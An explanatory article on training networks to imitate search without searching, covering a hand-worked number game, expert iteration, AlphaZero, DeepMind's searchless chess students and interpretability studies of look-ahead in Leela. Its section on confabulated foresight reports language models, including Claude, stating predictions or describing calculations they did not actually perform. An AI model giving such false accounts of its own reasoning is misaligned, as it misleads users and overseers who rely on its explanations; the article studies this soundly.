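# Training models on search traces so that they answer without searching: what they learn, and when their stated foresight is unfounded

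## Search, traces and what a student can learn from them

In artificial intelligence, search is a way of choosing an action by working out where each possible action leads. A search program starts from a state, which is a full description of the current situation, and applies the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and an action. It tries an action, then the possible responses to it, and so on until it reaches states whose value it can judge. Then it picks the action with the best prospects. Chess engines and route planners work like this. The method is reliable as long as the dynamics are right, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

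One way to reduce the computation needed for each answer is to search in advance. A search program, the teacher, solves many problems, and a neural network, the student, trains on the results until it can produce similar answers without searching. A chess network trained this way outputs a move directly from the position. A language model can also write a paragraph in which it compares the options, predicts the opponent's reply and reaches a decision, much as if it had searched. Tests are needed to determine whether the model did any computation that supports what it wrote, and a game small enough to solve by hand shows the possibilities.

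### A search small enough to do by hand

Two players share a number, which starts at 5. The first player either adds 2 or doubles it. The second player then either subtracts 1 or plays "halve", which halves an even number and leaves an odd number unchanged. The result is the first player's score, which the second player wants to keep low.

Adding 2 gives 7, which the second player can turn into 6 or leave at 7. Doubling gives 10, which the second player can turn into 9 or 5. These four results are the leaves of the search tree. The minimax rule works back from their values. A position where the second player moves is worth the lowest value below it, and a position where the first player moves is worth the highest. So 7 is worth 6, 10 is worth 5, and the first player should add 2. Someone who looked only at their own move would double, since 10 is more than 7. The line of best play for both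 sides, here *add 2, take 1*, is called the principal variation.

A search trace is the record of all this, with the states visited, the actions tried, the outcomes and the values:

```
start: 5
  add 2  -> 7
    take 1 -> 6    value 6
    halve  -> 7    value 7
    lowest is 6
  double -> 10
    take 1 -> 9    value 9
    halve  -> 5    value 5
    lowest is 5
  highest is 6: choose add 2
```

Real traces are much longer. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) logged searches through mazes as texts of thousands of words and numbers. A compressed trace is a shorter text that mentions only some branches and ends in a decision: "Doubling gives 10, but the opponent would halve that to 5. Adding 2 gives 7, and the worst reply takes it to 6, so I add 2." This trace omits the outcomes 9 and 7, although "the worst reply" depends on a comparison with one of them. Full compression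 leaves only the label, *add 2*.

### Sampling the tree, and training on the result

Plain minimax examines every leaf, which is infeasible in chess. Classical engines save work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips a branch once it can no longer affect the choice. Suppose a program playing the number game has valued adding 2 at 6. If it then finds that one reply to doubling leads to 5, it can skip the other reply.

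Monte Carlo tree search saves work by sampling instead. In the version that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe, each simulation walks down from the present state, and at every state $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

$n(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through $s$, $n(s,a)$ counts those that took action $a$ there, and $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from the latter for the player to move. The first term favours actions that have done well, the second favours actions that have been tried less often, and $c$ sets the balance between them. When a simulation reaches a state that is not yet in memory, the program adds that state, plays the game out (with random moves if it has no better way to choose them) and updates the counts along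 the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Those visit counts make a good training target, often called a policy target because a policy is a set of probabilities over actions. Suppose that, of 1,000 simulations in the number game, 800 go to adding 2 and 200 to doubling. A student can train on the most-visited move alone or on the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, which show that doubling was also a contender. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. After training on 100,000 positions, both networks failed to match the search's move about equally often (47.0% for the most-visited move alone, 47.7% for the proportions). But the network trained on proportions was stronger by 50 points, give or take 13, on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, presumably because its mistakes were less serious.

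They then repeated this process in a loop, which they called expert iteration. The student plays against itself to generate positions, the search computes a target for each, and the student trains on the targets. The next search uses the new student to choose which moves to explore, so both the student and the search improve. After three more batches of data, a Hex student that used no search at play time won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. A search guided by a network of this kind beat the unguided search in 97% of games, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations beat it in 56%.

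AlphaZero is the famous example of a network trained on the results of search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a position and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, an estimate of the final result $z$. Training minimises $(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$, plus a small penalty on large weights, where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the search supplies these probabilities at once for every position, while the value target is available only when the game ends.

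AlphaZero still searched when it played chess, but it examined only 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. It lost none of their 100 games. Learned judgement had replaced most of the search. The students considered here must answer without any search, and more and more of them are language models. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) train such models on the records of game-playing experts. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, they note that a chosen move preserves only the decision, visit proportions preserve the relative support for each option, and written-out continuations preserve the consequences behind the comparison.

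The usual way to teach a language model from such records is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of an existing model to predict given target texts word by word. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right]$$

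where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the target text, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of such pairs, and $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the target. Nothing in the formula refers to the game. Any internal process that makes the target text probable will do, and most of the text is easy. The compressed trace above has 27 words, counting numbers. For any other odd starting number it can stay as it is except for four of them, the 10, 5, 7 and 6. A student could predict the other 23 from the mere fact that the starting number is odd.

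### Four things behind one answer

If a student is given the rules and the number 5 and outputs that compressed trace without a mistake, it may have learned any of at least four quite different things, or a mix of them.

It may have an amortised answer, one that a network trained on many finished searches computes directly from the input. The word comes from accounting, and here it means that the computation needed for searching is done in training and spread over every later use. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) applies the word to chess networks. In the number game, the amortised answer can take very little computation. Adding 2 is best from every odd number and doubling is best from every even number above 2, so a student can play perfectly by checking whether the number is odd, without representing any of the opponent's replies.

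Internal look-ahead is more demanding. The network would have to represent future states internally, in this case something like the 10 and the 5 that follows it, and use them to choose its current action. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a strict standard for a related ability, planning a word ahead. An internal representation of the word must cause the model both to produce it later and to choose preceding words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model needs "an" if it is going to say "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, they found internal features for the coming noun, and switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely.

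They insist on intervention because reading a future word out of a network's activations is little proof that the network planned it. An observer could predict many words ahead for a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model does no planning. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) similarly distinguishes between information about the future that a network contains, the computation that constructs it, and its effect on the choice. Sion tried to recover the path not taken from a model's activations and scored 0.020, while a baseline given only the text and the chosen action scored 0.195. As Sion says, this is a failure of one instrument, and it leaves open whether the model represented the path in some other form.

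The model may also write the simulation out. A language model takes its own earlier output as input, so once it has written "10", it can apply the halving rule to that 10 and write "5". Such written steps can help a model reach the right answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models from scratch on synthetic school-maths problems in which a program can check every step. On problems of fifteen operations, models trained on correct worked solutions got 98.8% right, compared with 24.7% for models trained on answers alone.

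For games, the equivalent of their checker is a replay check, which carries out the stated actions in the real environment and compares the results with the stated predictions. Our student's text would pass, but a pass in a familiar situation is weaker evidence than it looks. Halving a doubled number always gives back the starting number, so the student could have copied that 5 from the prompt.

The last thing a student can learn is memorised style, the wording and layout of deliberation without correct content. A student that learned only this would get the number game right only for starting numbers it had more or less memorised. Combined with an amortised answer, memorised style can look impressive. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on worked solutions that they had swapped between unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly,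 although every solution they wrote belonged to some other problem. Their accuracy was high on short problems but fell to 20% at fifteen operations. Models with no written solution scored 88% and 25%, so the swapped text did not visibly improve the answers.

### Changing one rule

We can distinguish the four by letting the second player subtract 3 instead of 1 and stating this change in the prompt. The second player can then reduce 7 to 4, but can reduce 10 only to 7 or, by halving, to 5, so doubling is now the better move.

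| What the student acquired | At 5, old rule | At 5, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised answer (odd or even) | add 2 | add 2, since the shortcut ignores replies |
| Internal look-ahead | add 2 | double, if the look-ahead uses the rule in the prompt; add 2, if the old rule sits in the weights |
| Correct written simulation | add 2 | writes worst outcomes of 4 and 5, then doubles |
| Memorised style | add 2 | add 2, in the old paragraph or in new wording around old numbers |

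New starting numbers would have been a poor test, because the odd-or-even shortcut works for all of them. The choice of rule also matters. If "halve" cut even numbers to a fifth, doubling could end at 2 and adding 2 would still be best, so every student in the table could still give the right move. Only the written prediction, "halve that to 5", would show that a student had memorised the paragraph.

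Results from experiments of this sort are easy to overinterpret. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT lowered the success rate under the new values from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results without supplying target texts, raised it from 11.5% to 15.0%. On a text-based street-navigation task whose test replaced compass directions with left and right, SFT lowered accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%.

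To find out what the SFT models were doing when they failed, Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using moves from a search program as labels. They then built fake environments, in which the prompt gave new names for the four moves but the scoring still accepted only the old ones. The models scored nearly as well there as on the original task, so they were solving the puzzle while ignoring the new names. When the training prompts gave the moves random names that differed in each example, success with unseen names rose sharply and success in the fake environments collapsed.

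A student may ignore a rule because the rule never varied in training, so failing a test doesn't necessarily mean that the student cannot simulate. Passing is also ambiguous, because with enough variety in training the rule becomes one more input to an amortised answer. Renaming the moves in Sokoban leaves its dynamics unchanged, so it tests whether the student can read instructions more than whether it knows how boxes behave. Changing a transition, as in *take 3*, requires more of the student.

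### When stated foresight has nothing under it

A student's predictions can be unfounded for two reasons that call for different remedies. One is a gap in information. Suppose the game follows the original rules, except that the second player chooses one of the two replies beforehand, with equal probability, and seals it in an envelope. The teacher can look inside, but the student sees only the 5. When the envelope holds *take 1*, the teacher doubles and scores 9. When it holds *halve*, the teacher adds 2 and keeps 7. The reply in the envelope is privileged information, which means that the teacher has it when making the target but the student doesn't have it when answering.

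A student that imitates these texts faithfully will write "the opponent will take 1, so I double and finish on 9" half the time, and "the opponent will halve, so I add 2 and finish on 7" the other half. Each prediction is correct in half the games. The teacher averages 8 points and the student 6.75, which is less than the 7 it would average by always doubling. Deliberating longer cannot help, because the input does not contain the missing fact.

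*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) sets out the general problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) illustrates it with a stock trader who has inside knowledge, so every trade in the training data makes a profit. A model that imitates the trader without this knowledge predicts a profit whatever it buys or sells, because it treats its own action as evidence of a tip it never received.

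The other reason is a gap in computation. If the number game has no envelope and runs for twenty rounds, the student has every fact that the teacher has, but the tree has about a trillion leaves, and a network that answers in two sentences can follow very few of them. If the training texts contain confident final scores, the student will learn to give confident scores too. Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) covers both gaps. Its example of this one is a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates and uses a calculator too rarely because it copies that person's habits. More written steps or an actual search can close a gap in computation, but in the envelope game the student needs either the missing fact or a training text that admits ignorance.

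Confabulated foresight is a prediction stated as though it came from a simulation, when the model neither simulated it nor had grounds for it. Such a prediction can still be correct. The student with the envelope is right half the time but confabulates every time, because it states a certainty when it has grounds only for even odds. The odd-or-even student never simulates, but its prediction that "the worst reply takes it to 6" can rest on a regularity that holds for every odd number. In that case the prediction is sound, and only the implied account of how the student reached it is false.

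Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two cases in which the company's model, Claude, gave an account of its reasoning that its observed internal activity did not support. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly, but when asked how, it wrongly explained that it had carried the 1, as schoolchildren do. Its internal activity showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining the last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes gave a figure and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers could find no trace of the calculation. They say their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing trace is strong evidence of confabulation but not proof.

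An ordinary error is different from a confabulated prediction. A student that writes "10 halved is 4" and then reasons correctly from the 4 has made a mistake in a genuine calculation. The mistake is in one identifiable step, and correcting it also corrects the later steps that depend on it. With a confabulated prediction, there may be no faulty step, and correcting the text may not change the decision.

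When a model reaches a correct answer through an invalid step, it can be hard to tell from the text whether the model made an error and recovered, or already had the answer and wrote a step it did not use. On the hardest problems in Puduppully and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on valid solutions gave 2,376 correct answers, 750 of them with an invalid solution. None of the 750 failed on arithmetic. About half used the wrong quantity in some step, and most of the others did not parse. A checker can establish that a step uses the wrong quantity, but not which of the two explanations is right.

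## Chess networks that choose a move without searching

A chess network that outputs only a move has no written deliberation to imitate, so memorised style and written simulation can't explain what it learned. The remaining explanations are that it learned to map positions directly to good moves (an amortised answer) or that it looks ahead internally. Ratings and tests on unusual boards help to distinguish between these two, but the most direct evidence comes from changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect.

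### Turning engine evaluations into labels

Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. They ran the engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and recorded its estimate of the player's winning chances after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken more than 24 years without parallel computing. They left out everything else that Stockfish had worked out, including the line of play it expected.

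Stockfish counts advantages in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of $c$ into a win percentage with the formula

$$\text{win percentage} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

so an advantage of one pawn gives 59% and an advantage of three pawns gives 75%. A forced mate counted as 100%, however many moves it took. They then divided the scale into 128 equal bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the right bin.

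They compared three training targets. An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts the win percentage after that move. A state-value network takes only a position and predicts its win percentage. Behavioural cloning skips the percentages and trains the network to name Stockfish's preferred move. Each kind of network yields a player:

$$a_{\text{AV}} = \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a) \qquad a_{\text{SV}} = \arg\min_a \hat V(T(s,a)) \qquad a_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_a P(a\mid s)$$

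Here $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are predicted win percentages, $P$ is the probability that the cloning network gives to a move, and $T(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The opponent moves next in that position, so the state-value player chooses the move that leads to the lowest value. The two players that use win percentages run the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn. "Without search" therefore means that no player examines replies to its own next move.

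The comparison also bears on whether the student learned the dynamics. For the state-value player, an ordinary chess program makes each move and supplies the resulting position, whereas the action-value network must work out the move's effect on its own. With 40 million training examples each, these two players were about equally strong, at 264 and 252 Elo points above behavioural cloning (with margins of about 22). So the action-value network had probably learned what a single move does to the board. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioural cloning was weakest because its labels contain nothing about the moves that Stockfish rejected.

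The action-value network did not learn which moves are legal. When it could choose among all 1,968 moves that the notation can express, its highest-rated move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. Stockfish never rates illegal moves, so training had never pushed their values down. The cloning network, whose labels were all legal moves, chose a legal move 99.5% of the time.

### Strength and failures

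For their main results, the researchers trained action-value networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the full data and entered them in a tournament with other programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on it. Each player also tried 10,000 Lichess puzzles, positions in which one sequence of moves is clearly best. To solve a puzzle, a player had to find all of its own moves in the sequence.

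| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9M parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136M parameters | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270M parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
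| Stockfish, as used for the labels | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the students cannot have achieved these scores by memorising positions. But the largest student is 412 Elo points below its teacher, so by the usual Elo formula it would score about 9% against the teacher. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to playing strength. The largest student matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles but is 171 Elo points weaker in games. Leela's policy network plays as well as that student but solves far fewer puzzles.

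In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, the largest student earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Its rating against bots was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions that a bot would play on, and because bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably. They also warn that people and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

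Some of the student's failures follow from its input and labels. It receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also has no record of its own plans, and in won positions it may switch between plans until the win is gone. The top bin starts at a win percentage of about 99.2, which corresponds to an advantage of 13 pawns, so a mate in three, a mate in five and a huge material advantage can all have the same label. In one game the smallest student passed over a mate in three and started a mate in five, with nothing to ensure that it would continue the same way on its next turn. As a remedy, whenever a student rated its top five moves above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, so a search engine helped to finish games that the student had nearly won.

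Strong human players who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the student chose to capture a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. On the student's next turn, after the capture and the reply, its estimate agreed with Stockfish's. Following the line for one more exchange would have exposed the mistake, but the student had not done so.

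### Searchless play in 2026

Newer networks get more strength from less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) matched the strength of DeepMind's largest student with a thirtieth of the computation by using a transformer better suited to the geometry of the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a 191-million-parameter successor on Leela's self-play games to predict the share of search visits each move received. This network is rated 2374 when it picks a move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move (with margins of about 37), compared with 2299 for DeepMind's student on the same scale.

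Search still makes chess networks much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that plays at 1,658 Elo without search and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish and Leela, both using search, were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a leading engine rating list in April 2026.

Ratings from different sources are hard to compare. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows instructions about playing style, measured DeepMind's 136M student at 2584 and the 270M student at 2505. Both figures are higher than the original ones, and the ranking of the two models is reversed. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings used to support it come from online blitz or from games between engines. The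 only other games they know of are from an exhibition described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where Leela's BT4 policy network beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0.

### Unfamiliar boards

An out-of-distribution test can show how much a student depends on the kinds of position it trained on. Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start and changes little else. DeepMind's smallest student fell from 2054 to 1539 Elo when it played this variant.

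Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested knowledge of the rules separately from the quality of the moves. They trained a 270-million-parameter network by behavioural cloning on DeepMind's data, after removing every position that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed, on shuffled starting positions and on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, without restricting it to legal moves.

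| Test boards | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always moved the pieces correctly, even on boards unlike any in its training data, so it had learned rules that apply beyond that data. Its ability to choose the best move carried over much less well. Part of the decline comes from the test, which counts only Stockfish's first choice as correct even when many moves are about equally good, as they are at the start of a Chess960 game. The decline also depends on the type of position. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with promoted pieces, compared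 with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

Pieces move by the usual rules on all of these boards. The decisive test in the number game was to change a rule and state the change in the prompt, but these networks take only a board as input, so there is no way to tell them about a new rule. The closest equivalent is to change one detail on which a plan depends. In an example from Monroe and Chalmers, Black can trap a rook by advancing a pawn, and their network gave this move a probability of 37%. When they removed a white pawn on which the trap depended, the probability fell to 4.8%, although Black was now a pawn better off. One hand-picked position is weak evidence, but a systematic study of Leela started from small changes of this kind.

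### Looking for future moves inside Leela

Leela's policy network was also trained on the results of tree searches that an earlier network had guided. The version researchers have studied most is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them at every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The network scores each possible move from the final activations of the piece's starting and landing squares.

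Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might store information about future moves at the squares involved. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the information stored at h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

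About 22,500 puzzles were selected from 900,000 on Lichess. In each one, Leela favoured every move by the winning side, while a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of those moves a probability of at most 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that there would be one clear line to look for.

Activation patching tests whether the information stored in one place in a network affects its output. It uses two boards, the original puzzle and a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that the change would matter for a subtle reason. They ran Leela on the corrupted copy and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original puzzle, replaced one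 square's activation at one layer with the saved version, and let the computation continue. If Leela then gave the winning move a much lower probability, the replaced activation had held information that the network needed.

In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's landing square and the corrupted square, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The corrupted square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square dominated in the last layers.

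Attention-head ablation tests whether the choice of move depends on information passing between these squares. Patching had singled out one head, number 12 in layer 12. This head has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which determines how much information passes from one to the other. The researchers set only one weight to zero, the one for information passing from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

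Another ablation tests more directly whether the network models how pieces move. Leela has attention heads whose attention weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

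Probing tests whether an observer can read the future move directly from the activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train for this purpose while leaving the network itself alone. Theirs took the first move's landing square $t_1$ and gave each square $y$ a probability of being the landing square $t_3$ of the third move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

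where $h_y$ is the activation of square $y$, the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ come from training on 70% of the puzzles. On the other 30%, the probe's accuracy peaked at 92%, after layer 12. A probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. Patching and ablation point to the same squares, so the case does not rest on the probe alone.

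Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. This fits less well with the other results, because the third move often makes sense only after that reply. Jenner and colleagues think the reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a type 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a type 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

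This sorting reveals differences that the averages had concealed. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out is the most important one in 112 puzzles, but it matters much less in other types. It is also more important when the line ends in checkmate. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. For longer lines, patching the landing square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some types and almost none in others. The mechanism is clearly specialised, but it is not tied to the third move, since the network tended to process the same pattern of squares in a similar way when it occurred later in a line.

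The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz puts this move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. These results don't show that Leela reliably calculates seven moves ahead.

Cruz also tested whether the network takes more than one line into account. This required positions where Leela gave substantial probability to two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only about 600 of the 4 million puzzles in the Lichess database met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. A player who compares two plans would behave this way, since damage to one plan makes the other more attractive. But the samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each type Cruz plotted.

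### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines some that it failed. The paper uses a version of the logit lens, which switches off the later layers and feeds the activations at an earlier layer into the network's output stage. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. The moves get better with depth, but unevenly. Stopped after layer 10, the network plays at about 1080 Elo, compared with 2268 for the full network.

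Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when an intermediate layer has the correct solution but the final output doesn't. The correct move in these puzzles was usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

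The network has 15 layers, and a position often has only a few plausible moves, so some intermediate layer might pick the right move by luck. To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that the network had forgotten. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to give each later winning move a probability above 50% once the correct moves before it had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

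The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same shift from the third move's landing square to the first move's, with somewhat smaller effects. Setting the single attention weight to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, this cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last processing step, so the reversal often happens in that step.

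Errors in the training search do not explain why the network preferred quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles. The network had trained to match that search's visit counts, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles.

They suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play, which helps it in most games but misleads it when the winning move is a sacrifice. To test this, they found the direction in the activations that made the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved, while pushes in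 random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the preference helps to cause the failures, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often the network had already found the solution. The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward bold moves, so anything that makes the network bolder will solve some of them, even when look-ahead hasn't found the answer.

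Look-ahead is thus one of several influences on the move, and the last layers can override it. A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network can't assume that it will determine the move, and a wrong move doesn't prove that look-ahead was absent. A similar problem is visible in the output of language models that write out a deep line and then choose a move that doesn't follow from it.

Further training can correct some of these errors. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned BT4, a newer Leela network, by having it play against itself without search. In 71% of the puzzle positions where BT4 had chosen wrongly, the correct move was its second choice, and the fine-tuned network chose correctly in 29% of those. It chose correctly in none of the 390 positions where BT4 had given the correct move a probability below 5%.

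### From selected puzzles to ordinary play

The 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied are 2.5% of those they started with. They kept only puzzles with one best line that Leela would play and a weaker network would miss. This selection suits their stated aim of an existence proof, because look-ahead should be easiest to find in these positions, but it can't be used to estimate how often the network looks ahead in a game. In most positions several moves are reasonable and the opponent has several good replies, so there is no single third move for a probe to find.

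The selection also skewed the sample towards sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. When the two squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker. The result of the most striking test was reversed, with more harm done by setting the other 4,095 attention weights to zero than by removing the one that was supposed to matter.

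Training a chess network to solve puzzles better can make it play worse. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned BT4 directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in games fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original network.

To count as searching, the network would have to compare several moves and take the replies to each into account. Jenner and colleagues deliberately claim less. They tested look-ahead along a single line and did not examine whether Leela compares lines. Of these studies, Cruz's experiment with two lines comes closest to showing a comparison. The evidence that the network considers replies is the weakest. Probes can read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares where those moves land had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where those squares were distinct.

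Cruz concedes that these results can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned thousands of tactical patterns, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook, each involving the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching either square would then weaken that pattern and strengthen competing ones, much as happened in the experiments, even if the network never worked out a future position step by step. The specialised heads that Cruz found also fit this explanation. However, the ablation of the piece-movement heads suggests that the network does work out at least some consequences of a future move for the current position.

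By the definition used here, Leela has internal look-ahead in some tactical positions, but no study has shown that it searches. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's student may have learned something similar because its architecture and strength are comparable to Leela's, but they did not test this.

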